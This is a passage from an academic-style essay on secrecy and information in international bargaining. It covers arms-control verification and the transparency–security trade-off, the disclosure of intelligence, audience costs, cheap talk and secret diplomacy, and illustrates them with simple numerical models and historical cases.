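| **A stays ignorant** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.25, 3.25 |
| **A learns the value** | 3.25, 2.25 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by learning, so both learn and end up no better off than when neither was informed. If learning costs each side 0.2, both still learn, and each ends at 2.3. Mutual ignorance here saves only the cost of finding out, and a state that stays ignorant alone does worse than if it had learned too. Average total spending is lowest when exactly one side is informed, at 4.5 instead of 5.

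Secret looking does more damage in the coin-toss example. If A has seen that it will win, it refuses to split the prize, so its willingness to split suggests that it may have seen that it will lose. If B thinks there is a probability *r* that A has looked, A's agreement raises B's estimate of its own chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*). Once *r* is above about 59%, B does better by refusing, so the bargain can fail even if A never looked.

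In the card game, by contrast, A has no reason to look if B can see it looking, because A's expected payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Rivals may therefore keep an agreement not to investigate something if any investigation would be visible and the other side's response would leave the investigator worse off. Visibility alone is not enough, since in Wärneryd's contest A gains from learning the value even though B knows that A has learned it.

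Missile submarines that stay hidden do so mainly because the sea is hard to search, rather than because rival navies choose not to look. Navies have every reason to search for each other's submarines. Stefanick recalls that the US Maritime Strategy of 1986 openly called for attack submarines to enter the protected Soviet waters and threaten the missile submarines there in every phase of a war.

### What a rival can infer from silence

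A state that does not look can still draw conclusions from its rival's silence, as the unravelling argument shows. Suppose a state's strength is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the state knows its strength and can easily prove it, and it wants to seem as strong as possible. If every state kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 2.5, so states with a strength of 3 or 4 would reveal it. The rival would then take silence to mean 1 or 2, so a state with a strength of 2 would reveal it as well. Only a state with a strength of 1 would have nothing to gain by revealing it, so the rival could infer its strength from its silence. Wärneryd thinks that a powerful state has an incentive to show its power, so non-disclosure "could only signal weakness", though he allows that a state might hide its present strength while building up more.

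The argument fails when a strong state also has a reason to keep quiet. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) models a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack preemptively if the state were becoming strong. Under some conditions, the state reveals nothing. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, there is a small chance that B's government is the kind that might share its weapons with terrorists. If B proves that it is armed, A may take this as a sign that B's government is that kind and attack. Armed and unarmed states then both stay silent, so A cannot tell them apart.

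Silence is also less revealing when proof is impossible or would destroy what it was meant to show. A navy could prove that its submarines were at sea by giving their positions, but that would expose them. In these cases the silent state still knows the truth, so it holds private information that its rival may discover by spying.

When neither side has learned the fact, as with the seabed before anyone has drilled, there is nothing to disclose and silence reveals nothing. This holds only if each side also believes that the other is ignorant. Suppose that in the example with four levels of strength, the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the state knows its own level. A state that knows it is at 3 or 4 will still reveal its level, but one that knows it is at 1 or 2 can now stay silent, because the rival cannot distinguish it from a state that does not know. The rival should then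 estimate a silent state's strength at about 2.2, lower than the 2.5 it would assume if it were sure that the state did not know.

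## The case for revealing only enough to show compliance

A state that wants to prove it is keeping an arms agreement may have to admit its rival to places that hold other secrets. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and defended, which could help an attacker. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Fear of cheating does not explain enough, in their view, because a state could relieve that fear by allowing inspections.

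### The order of moves

In their model, states A and B divide disputed issues worth 1 in each period. B may arm, and A tries to detect it. Each period runs as follows.

1. A finds out whether it has detected any attempt by B to arm in the previous period. A can miss an attempt but never gets a false alarm.
2. A either offers B a split of the disputed issues or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. Costly action ends the game.
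3. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends in conflict.
4. If B has accepted, it decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once, and B can demand more from then on.

Suppose each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, which makes the whole stream of periods worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.05 and succeeds with probability 0.2. Conflict is worth 5 to A and 3.5 to B, so it destroys 1.5 of the 10. If B were armed, conflict would be worth 8.5 to B.

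Without a deal, B will try to arm, because an attempt uses up only 0.05 and brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (8.5 − 3.5) = 0.9. B could expect about 5.29 from arming in peace even if A conceded nothing in the meantime, and A will not take less than 5. Together they would need about 10.29, but B's attempts leave only 9.82 to share. A therefore fights or builds up its own arms, and A ends with 5 and B with 3.5.

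### A deal without inspectors

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B admits nobody and A relies on its own satellites and spies. A gives B a better split than B could get by fighting, and withdraws it if B cheats. The most that A can add is the 1.5 that conflict would have destroyed, since beyond that A would do better to fight. B complies if what it expects to lose by cheating is at least as much as what it expects to gain:

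*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

Here *δ* is the discount factor, 0.9, *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, *k* is the cost of an attempt, and *τ* is the chance that A detects one. *S* is the amount the deal saves, 1.5, *N* is what B would get once armed, 8.5, and *P* is what B gets if A punishes it, 3.5. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because A detects a failed attempt.

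If A detects an attempt with probability 0.2, B expects to gain 0.85 by cheating and to lose 0.9 × 0.36 × 1.5, or 0.49. B would cheat, so A will not sign. A closed deal becomes possible when A's chance of detection reaches about 0.54.

The required level of monitoring is higher when B can arm quickly or when the weapons would change the balance of power more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter more when none are allowed. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because they are large and unlike anything in civilian use.

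### A deal with inspectors

B can raise the chance of detection by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting on its own activities. If these measures told A only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, and detection would never have to be perfect. In the example, a detection probability of 0.54 or higher would be enough. Coe and Vaynman stress that a deal would be possible however much B had to gain by cheating. If A would notice cheating at once, signing a deal leaves A no less able to respond than it would have been without one.

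The word "always" is justified only if B can do little arming before A can react. If the chance of success in the example were 0.4 a period instead of 0.2, B would gain more by cheating (1.75) than it would lose (1.35), even if A were certain to catch it. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by making the periods short. That is reasonable for battleships, but less so for any weapon that a state could finish between inspections.

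Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is arming. Suppose each extra 0.1 of detection shifts 0.1 of the value of conflict from B to A, because A learns more about B's defenses. A deal must then meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is the same inequality as before, except that *τ* is now the chance of detection with B's cooperation and *P* is what B would get from a conflict that began while B was open. The minimum rises from 0.54 to about 0.60. A could now do better by fighting, so it wants a larger share of the deal. This leaves B with a smaller share and makes it more tempted to arm.

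The security requirement is that A must not prefer attacking to keeping the deal, while B must not prefer expelling the inspectors and arming:

1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W* is what A would get from conflict while B is open, and *C* is what B would get from conflict after closing again, which is 3.5 in the example. The 1 is the present period, which the two sides have already divided. What A could get by attacking and what B could get by closing and arming must not add up to more than the total available to share. In the example, B needs about 4.44 from the deal to stay open, which leaves at most 5.56 for A. Once detection exceeds about 0.76, A has learned enough to get more than 5.56 by attacking.

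**Detection levels that can support a deal**

| Conflict value shifted to A by each extra 0.1 of detection | Least detection that deters B from cheating | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | no limit | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.48 | no |

With these numbers, the range disappears when the shift exceeds about 0.13. Both sides would still gain from a deal, and B would willingly admit any number of inspectors if A could commit to not using what they saw. A, the inspecting side, cannot make that commitment, so it has a commitment problem. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect. In that version, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

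The risk that inspections pose to the host depends largely on what else is kept near the inspected site. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and often separate from military sites, so inspectors can check a ban on making nuclear material at modest risk to the host. Turning that material into weapons is a smaller job that a state could do at many military bases, and it can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Easy access to those bases might have given the United States a list of targets.

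### Iraq's palaces

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed inspectors for years. Drawing on a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hidden weapons.

Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and guarding Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about the guards. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest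 request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological program for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the unravelling argument does not apply when a state has another reason for secrecy, as Saddam did.

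Coe and Vaynman go further and say that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This claim seems weaker than their account of why Saddam refused. They assume American leaders wanted him gone mainly because of the weapons. If those leaders would have tried to remove him anyway, better inspections would not have saved him. Iraq also planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

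### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington and London after the First World War limited large warships but did not provide for inspectors, and none were needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think these mattered much.

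The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription allowed an army to expand quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon be making bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that those inspections had worked.

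Britain would not accept inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials also worried about what Japan might learn about American defenses in the Philippines.

This comparison may be the best evidence for the theory because it involves the same states in the same years, so their overall relations cannot explain why they limited ships but not aircraft. Britain's fear does not quite fit the model, though. In the model, disclosure is dangerous because the state that is looking may use what it learns to fight. British ministers worried partly that France would see how weak Britain was and stop believing its promise, in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to help against a German attack.

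### Missiles that satellites could and could not see

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also put more American secrets at risk. The agency also calculated which side would gain more from what inspectors happened to see, and expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research.

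In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at their current levels, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in some American plants either. In 1972 the two governments reached an agreement, SALT I, which they negotiated partly through a back channel. By then they could use satellites to check compliance. Silos were visible by satellite but the missiles themselves were not, so SALT I limited launchers rather than the missiles covered by the 1964 proposal.

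That detail is hard to explain without the trade-off, but satellites may not be the only reason for the agreement. According to the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, so it had less to lose from a limit.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s, which were carried on vehicles and could be moved at night. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused. American agencies then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Officials nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the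 Soviets inspect even the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA suggested doing without inspections.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned these missiles. It allowed short-notice inspections only at some sites and let each side watch the gates of one production plant in the other's country. The Soviet plant made both a banned missile and a permitted one, so the Americans designed a sensor that could tell them apart without showing how the permitted one was built. Both governments accepted that some cheating would still be possible.

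Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that secrecy protected the army from embarrassment more than it protected the country from attack. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) likewise stresses that the trade-off depends on what each side believes it must keep secret, and that such beliefs can change.

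British ministers in the early 1930s had a rather similar secret and judged it too risky to reveal. An outsider therefore cannot tell how severe the trade-off is from the weapons and sensors alone. This makes the theory harder to test, because someone who knows that a negotiation succeeded will tend to conclude that the leaders thought the risk small. Records written before the outcome are the best protection against this. Coe and Vaynman have many such records from the British cabinet, but they rely more on memoirs for the Soviet side.

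### What the 40% figure measures

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjustment for inflation. This figure measures only the size of the rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examined, not the share of arming that the trade-off caused. The two sides would have spent much of the money under any agreement they discussed, and some of it went on weapons that nobody had proposed to limit.

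Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings to differ in period, weapons and type of state, so the settings are not a random sample either. Their variety helps to show that the problem is not peculiar to nuclear missiles or the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman found a severe trade-off in some negotiations in each setting, and conclude that it could be responsible for "a substantial portion" of failures to control arms. The inference is reasonable, but the 40% figure does not measure how large that portion is.

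### Exposing a cheat without exposing the source

A state checking a rival's compliance has its own secrets, and may be unable to report cheating without revealing how it found out. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this the disclosure dilemma. It arises when publishing the evidence would help hold the violator to the rules (an "incrimination benefit") but would also let the violator or others change their behavior in ways that harm the publishing state (an "adaptation cost"). During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from these that the graves were being watched, and could then go back and scatter the evidence.

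A draft of *Secrets in Global Governance* gives two nuclear examples. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons program. Officials recognized that publishing this intelligence would help other countries stop Pakistan, but they kept it secret. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration published its intelligence on Soviet missiles and gained a great deal of support. In March 1963 the director of central intelligence circulated an assessment that the disclosures had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence.

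This matters for the closed deals in Coe and Vaynman's model. If A can punish B alone, it doesn't have to explain how it knows B cheated. But if punishment means sanctions that other countries must join, deterrence depends on the chance that A will both detect cheating and be willing to prove it. Suppose A detects 60% of attempts, which is enough for a closed deal in the example. If A keeps quiet about half of the attempts it detects to protect its sources, B faces a 30% chance of punishment and will cheat.

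A government might try to publish its conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because other countries have little reason to believe an accusation they cannot check.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organization that can keep secrets. A state gives the organization the raw intelligence, experts there examine it, and the organization publishes only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader. By their count, almost half of international organizations have some procedure for confidential information.

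Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. They assembled new data on the intelligence that states had given the agency and compared the data with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

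The theory most directly predicts the increase in sharing, although the agency might have improved its protection because members already wanted to share more. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. States may have built fewer facilities because they expected to be caught, or they may have become better at avoiding suspicion.

An organization that depends on secret intelligence has other weaknesses. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, accept that this dependence gives well-informed states subtle influence, since they can choose which violations to report. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to its own member states. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing risky for both the agencies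 that supply it and the inspectors who receive it, but still critical to effective verification. In Iraq, information went the other way, from inspection teams to a hostile government. An outside inspector can ease the transparency–security trade-off only if the inspected state is confident that this will not happen.

Treaty inspections can ease the disclosure dilemma. Egel and Vaynman note that a government can tell allies and adversaries what it learned through treaty monitoring without revealing its own intelligence sources. The bargaining model leaves out this advantage of open deals.

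A government may have reason to keep quiet about a violation even if it would lose nothing by revealing its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing a violation can weaken the rules it was meant to defend, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they had thought and feel more threatened by it. On this view, a state that keeps quiet may be trying to preserve the agreement.

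### Domestic upheaval as another explanation

Jane Vaynman has since offered a different account of when rivals sign arms agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she counts about 225 such agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside one state makes them more likely. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make the other state less certain about its rival, and that uncertainty creates an opportunity for agreement even if the other state does not believe the change is for the better.

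It can do so in two ways. Friendly states that had been restraining themselves informally may begin to doubt each other and sign a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Vaynman calls this hedging. Hostile states that had expected each other to cheat may begin to think cooperation could work, but will try it only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this risking.

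A small example shows how both can follow from the same payoffs. Suppose a state gains 5 from mutual restraint with a rival that complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 8 with no monitoring, 4 if the two exchange reports and 1 if it has inspectors. Reports reduce its payoff by 0.5 and inspections by 1.5, including the loss from any secrets they reveal. No restraint is worth 0.

**Expected value of each kind of restraint**

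| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Agreement with reports | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.7 | −3.6 | −1.9 | no restraint |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | inspections |
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | reports |
| 90% | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | informal restraint |

If a state's confidence that its rival will comply falls from 90% to 70%, it moves from informal restraint to an agreement with reports. If its confidence rises from 10% to 50%, it moves from an arms race to an agreement with inspections.

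Vaynman reads the INF Treaty this way. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* predicts that agreements become more likely when a rival's politics change, even if the weapons and the means of monitoring them stay the same. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model predicts no change in that case unless the new leaders also see the risks of inspection differently or have less to gain from cheating. In their model, the rival's hostility does not matter if monitoring is sufficient, whereas in *Enemies in Agreement* a state's beliefs about its rival determine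 whether it wants an agreement and how much monitoring it will ask for.

The trade-off better explains why rivals limit one weapon and not another. Upheaval in Germany or Japan would have made foreign governments less certain about both ships and aircraft, yet the rivals limited only ships. Vaynman's theory better explains why friendly states suddenly write down rules they were already following. In the bargaining model, such states have little reason to do so if neither was tempted to arm.

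The INF Treaty cannot show which of them is right, because the Soviet leadership, the American inspection plan and Reagan's position at home all changed within a few years. A better test would compare many pairs of rivals before and after a change of leader, with no new sensors in between. Vaynman's collection of agreements suits this test better than three sets of negotiations do.

Both explanations may also be true of the same treaty. Vaynman counts the exposure of vulnerabilities among the drawbacks of monitoring. If inspections in the example revealed enough to lower a state's payoff by 2.5 instead of 1.5, a state that put its rival's chance of complying at 50% would expect to lose 0.5 by signing. The upheaval would have made it willing to consider an agreement, but it would still refuse the inspections.

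## The case for and against secret talks

The main objection to bargaining in secret is that private statements are poor evidence of what a leader intends. Leaders who go back on a public threat or promise will suffer for it, but they may lose nothing by going back on a private one.

### Why public words can bind

This argument rests on audience costs. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a public confrontation between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down grows as the confrontation continues.

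Suppose war would leave a determined leader worse off by 1 and a reluctant one by 4, and backing down after a public threat would leave either worse off by 3. If the rival defies the threat, the determined leader fights and the reluctant one backs down. After a private threat, backing down carries no penalty, so both would do it. The penalty for backing down publicly, called an audience cost, also discourages bluffing. If a concession is worth 2, the reluctant leader gains by making a public threat only if the chance of a concession is above 60%. A rival that hears a public threat therefore has some reason to believe it.

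Public threats can also trap the leaders who make them. If the penalty for backing down rises from zero by 1 each week, the determined leader will prefer war to retreat after the first week, and the reluctant leader will do so after the fourth.

Michael Tomz showed in a 2007 experiment that audience costs exist. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and a co-author, 2011) points out that the experiment did not compare these costs with the political penalty for going to war. If voters punish a costly war more than a retreat, a leader who has made a threat still has a political reason to back down. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, people in a threatened country expected the other side's leader to face a penalty for backing down, and about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader.

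On this view, what states say in private is cheap talk. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when interests partly conflict. Suppose the importance of an issue to state A is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and only A knows the value. Its rival B wants to concede exactly that much, but A wants 0.1 more. If B believed any exact figure A gave, A would always overstate the value by 0.1.

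A can credibly tell B only whether the amount is above or below 0.3. B will then concede 0.65 or 0.15, the average in each case. If the true amount is 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is equally far from both concessions, so A gains nothing by lying, whatever the true amount. If A wanted at least 0.25 more than B wished to concede, even this rough message would not be credible. Two rivals with wholly opposed interests cannot tell each other anything by cheap talk.

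### Giving way without humiliation

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) models a crisis in which the leader making a threat and the leader receiving it both have domestic audiences. He finds that a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as effective, because the recipient can give in without political damage at home.

The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and are not Kurizaki's equilibrium. Suppose state B loses 2 if it concedes in private, 6 if it concedes in public, and 5 if it goes to war. If A threatens B in private and B thinks there is a 50% chance that A means it, B expects to lose 2.5 by refusing and 2 by conceding, so it concedes. If A makes the threat in public and B is certain that A means it, B expects to lose 5 by refusing and 6 by conceding, so it fights.

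Private threats do not always work better than public ones. In this example, a private threat fails if B thinks there is less than a 40% chance that A means it. A public threat that B fully believed would succeed if B lost only 4 by conceding in public. Secrecy therefore helps most when B already takes A seriously and would find a public retreat humiliating.

Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and a British judge, Lord Alverstone, met to settle it. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that the United States would draw the line itself if the tribunal deadlocked. Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main points, and Britain could present the result as a legal ruling. But Roosevelt had also quietly sent troops to Alaska, so Britain could judge his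 intentions by more than his words. Alverstone may also simply have thought the American case was better.

### How private words can inform

Private messages can change a rival's beliefs. In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as possible, that it could not guarantee neutrality. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that his government had dropped the idea of war because of the warning.

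In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) argues that Germany's answer was convincing because it was dangerous to give. Russia might have responded by allying with France, Germany's enemy since their war six years earlier. Because Germany took that risk, Russia could infer that Austria-Hungary's survival mattered a great deal to Germany.

In Trager's model, one state first decides whether to threaten another. The threatened state decides whether to give way and whether to prepare for conflict, and then either can start a war. Suppose a threat has an even chance of winning a concession, and otherwise drives the other state into an alliance that leaves the threatener worse off by 6 units. Making the threat is worthwhile only if the concession is worth more than 6 units to the threatener, so the threat shows how much the issue matters to it, even though making the threat has no direct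 effect on payoffs. If the other state could only give way or stand firm, any state might make the threat, however little it cared about the issue, so the threat would convey nothing.

Threatened states do respond in such ways. After Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War, Russia colluded with France and Sardinia to strip Austria of northern Italy. A determined state may also stay silent to avoid such a response, preferring to surprise an unprepared rival even though a warning would sometimes have made the rival give way. Some wars in Trager's model happen for this reason.

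Anne Sartori argues that private words are also believable because states want others to believe them in later disputes. Suppose a bluff has a 60% chance of winning a concession worth 3 and a 40% chance of being exposed, which would end the state's reputation for honesty. Bluffing is worthwhile only if that reputation is worth less than 4.5. A leader who will soon leave office, or who rarely deals with that rival, may value it less. Trager doubts that reputation explains the 1876 case, because Germany's answer was too vague for anyone to call it a broken promise later.

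Negotiators can also show proof in a private meeting. In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria-Hungary.

Trager and Sartori both argue that private diplomacy is not just empty talk. Neither shows that secrecy makes a message more convincing, and Trager says his mechanism works equally well in public.

### Speaking to two audiences

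A speaker who wants to give two listeners different impressions can be more honest in private. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed such situations in 1989. Suppose a government is either firm or flexible. The table shows what it gains by seeming firm rather than flexible.

**Gain from seeming firm**

| | In the rival's eyes | In voters' eyes | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm government** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
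| **Flexible government** | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The flexible government wants its rival to know that a deal is possible, so it tells the truth in private. In public it also has to impress its voters, and it gains 2 overall by claiming to be firm. A firm government makes the same claim, so the rival learns nothing from their public statements.

When the payoffs are different, a second audience makes a message more believable. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) models symbolic gestures and concludes that a politician can show support for one group only by alienating another. By the same reasoning, a conciliatory speech to hostile voters is better evidence of a leader's intentions than the same words in a private meeting.

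Some leaders threaten a rival in public and reassure it in private, as John F. Kennedy did over American missiles in Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. Yoder (2026), following the economist Thomas Schelling, explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a threat works only if the other side believes it will be spared if it gives way. But Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder to make credible than a threat. A rising state, for instance, may be cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop.

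### Hiding a clash together

Rival states sometimes hide clashes that both sides know about from everyone else. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that they may do this to keep a limited war from growing. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American leaders found out but kept quiet, because the news might have created public pressure to strike back at the Soviet Union.

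Two rival governments can both keep quiet about their fighting without agreeing to do so. Each can see that the other is avoiding publicity and can take this as a sign that it wants to keep the fighting limited. But they are also hiding the information that would be most useful to voters deciding whether to support a war.

In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Schuessler sees a tension in the theory. Escalation must be damaging enough that all the major powers want to avoid it, yet likely enough that they bother to hide the fighting. If leaders could easily ignore public anger, they would not need secrecy. The theory fits best where leaders want restraint but doubt they could maintain it if the fighting became public.

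### When asking for talks looks weak

A state may avoid proposing talks because its rival could take the proposal as willingness to accept worse terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, traces this problem to Schelling's trade-off between the shared gains from cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms. If an American official seems too eager for an arms agreement with Russia, Russia may demand concessions over Ukraine in return.

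A hotline can have the same problem. Weisiger suggests that the more American officials stress the hotline's importance, the more China can show resolve by not answering.

A secret offer hides a government's eagerness from its domestic critics and from other states, but the rival still sees it. Weisiger thinks that pressure from other countries or international organizations can help, because neither rival then has to take the lead.

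### The democratic objection

Critics of secret diplomacy hold that citizens should be able to judge commitments that may cost them money or lead them into war. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Voters cannot reject a bad promise or punish the leader who made it if they have never heard of it. The ISSF roundtable similarly argues that voters may feel a leader who wages a covert war has bypassed checks and balances, even if they would have supported the policy.

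Wilson later explained that he objected to secret agreements, not private discussions. Voters can still judge a deal negotiated in private if governments publish the terms before anyone approves them, but not if the terms stay secret. Even when the terms are published, voters cannot know what alternatives the negotiators rejected.

Defenders of secrecy answer that a war would harm citizens more than a period of ignorance would. E-International Relations' *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*, by Corneliu Bjola, points out that this reasoning sets no limits, since officials could justify almost anything by the hope of a breakthrough. But banning secret talks entirely is also a problem, because they may be the only way for enemies to reach the point of talking openly.

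Bjola proposes that officials ask how likely a worse outcome is without secret talks, which lines they will not cross, whether an open channel could work, and whether secrecy itself might do harm. These are sensible questions, but the officials answering them would often be the ones who want the secrecy. Without an outside check, such as a briefing for a few legislators, this process would do little to meet the democratic objection.

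### Allies, legislatures and leaks

Allies object that a great power may trade away their interests in talks they know nothing about. The two Canadian members of the tribunal refused to sign the Alaska ruling, and many Canadians thought Britain had sacrificed Canada to please the United States. Privacy made it easier for Britain to give way but did not benefit Canada. An ally that merely suspects such a bargain may start to arm itself or seek its own deal with the rival.

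Legislatures can also reject what negotiators have agreed. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and they may resent being asked to approve terms they had no part in shaping. Bjola says that secrecy can make negotiators overestimate what they can carry out at home, which is a common explanation for the failure of the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. According to an event report from Tufts University, early private meetings can build trust and widen the range of possible deals, but the public may feel blindsided if the secrecy lasts too long.

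That report also describes the position of mediators in half-secret talks. The public expects progress, but the mediators cannot reveal who is obstructing it, so they take the blame. Opponents of a deal may leak true or false details to disrupt it.

Even a small risk of leaks can undo the advantage of a private threat. In the example based on Kurizaki's argument, B loses 2 by conceding, or 6 if there is a leak. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A means its private threat, B will concede only if the chance of a leak is below 12.5%.

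In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) study what happens after a leak. In their model, members of two groups repeatedly play a stag hunt. Each group is either normal or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. Hostile groups always fight. One side can send a costly private reassurance, which sometimes leaks along with its result. If everyone learns that a reassurance led to peace, they can infer that both groups are normal, and peace can then last. If it led to conflict, they may expect more conflict, which gives even normal groups a reason to fight.

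Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that leaders should make public pledges where one visible success would win people over, and otherwise use back channels. The two lasting outcomes follow naturally from the stag hunt. Their claim that private reassurance makes new conflicts rarer is less secure, because the calculation behind it assumes that a normal group loses nothing when it holds back against a hostile one, while their payoff table gives it a loss.

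### Promises that are easy to deny

A government that breaks a secret promise can deny making it. Its rival may have no proof, and a new leader may not know what the previous leader promised.

The other side can still threaten to reveal the promise. Suppose a leader would gain 1 by breaking a secret promise but lose 4 if the rival then revealed it and the public believed the rival. If the probability of that is 0.3, the leader expects to lose 1.2, which is more than the gain, and so keeps the promise. If the only evidence is an unrecorded conversation, the probability might be 0.1. The expected loss would then be 0.4, and the leader would break the promise. Written records make secret deals harder to deny, but they also make damaging leaks more likely.

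### What friendly behavior reveals

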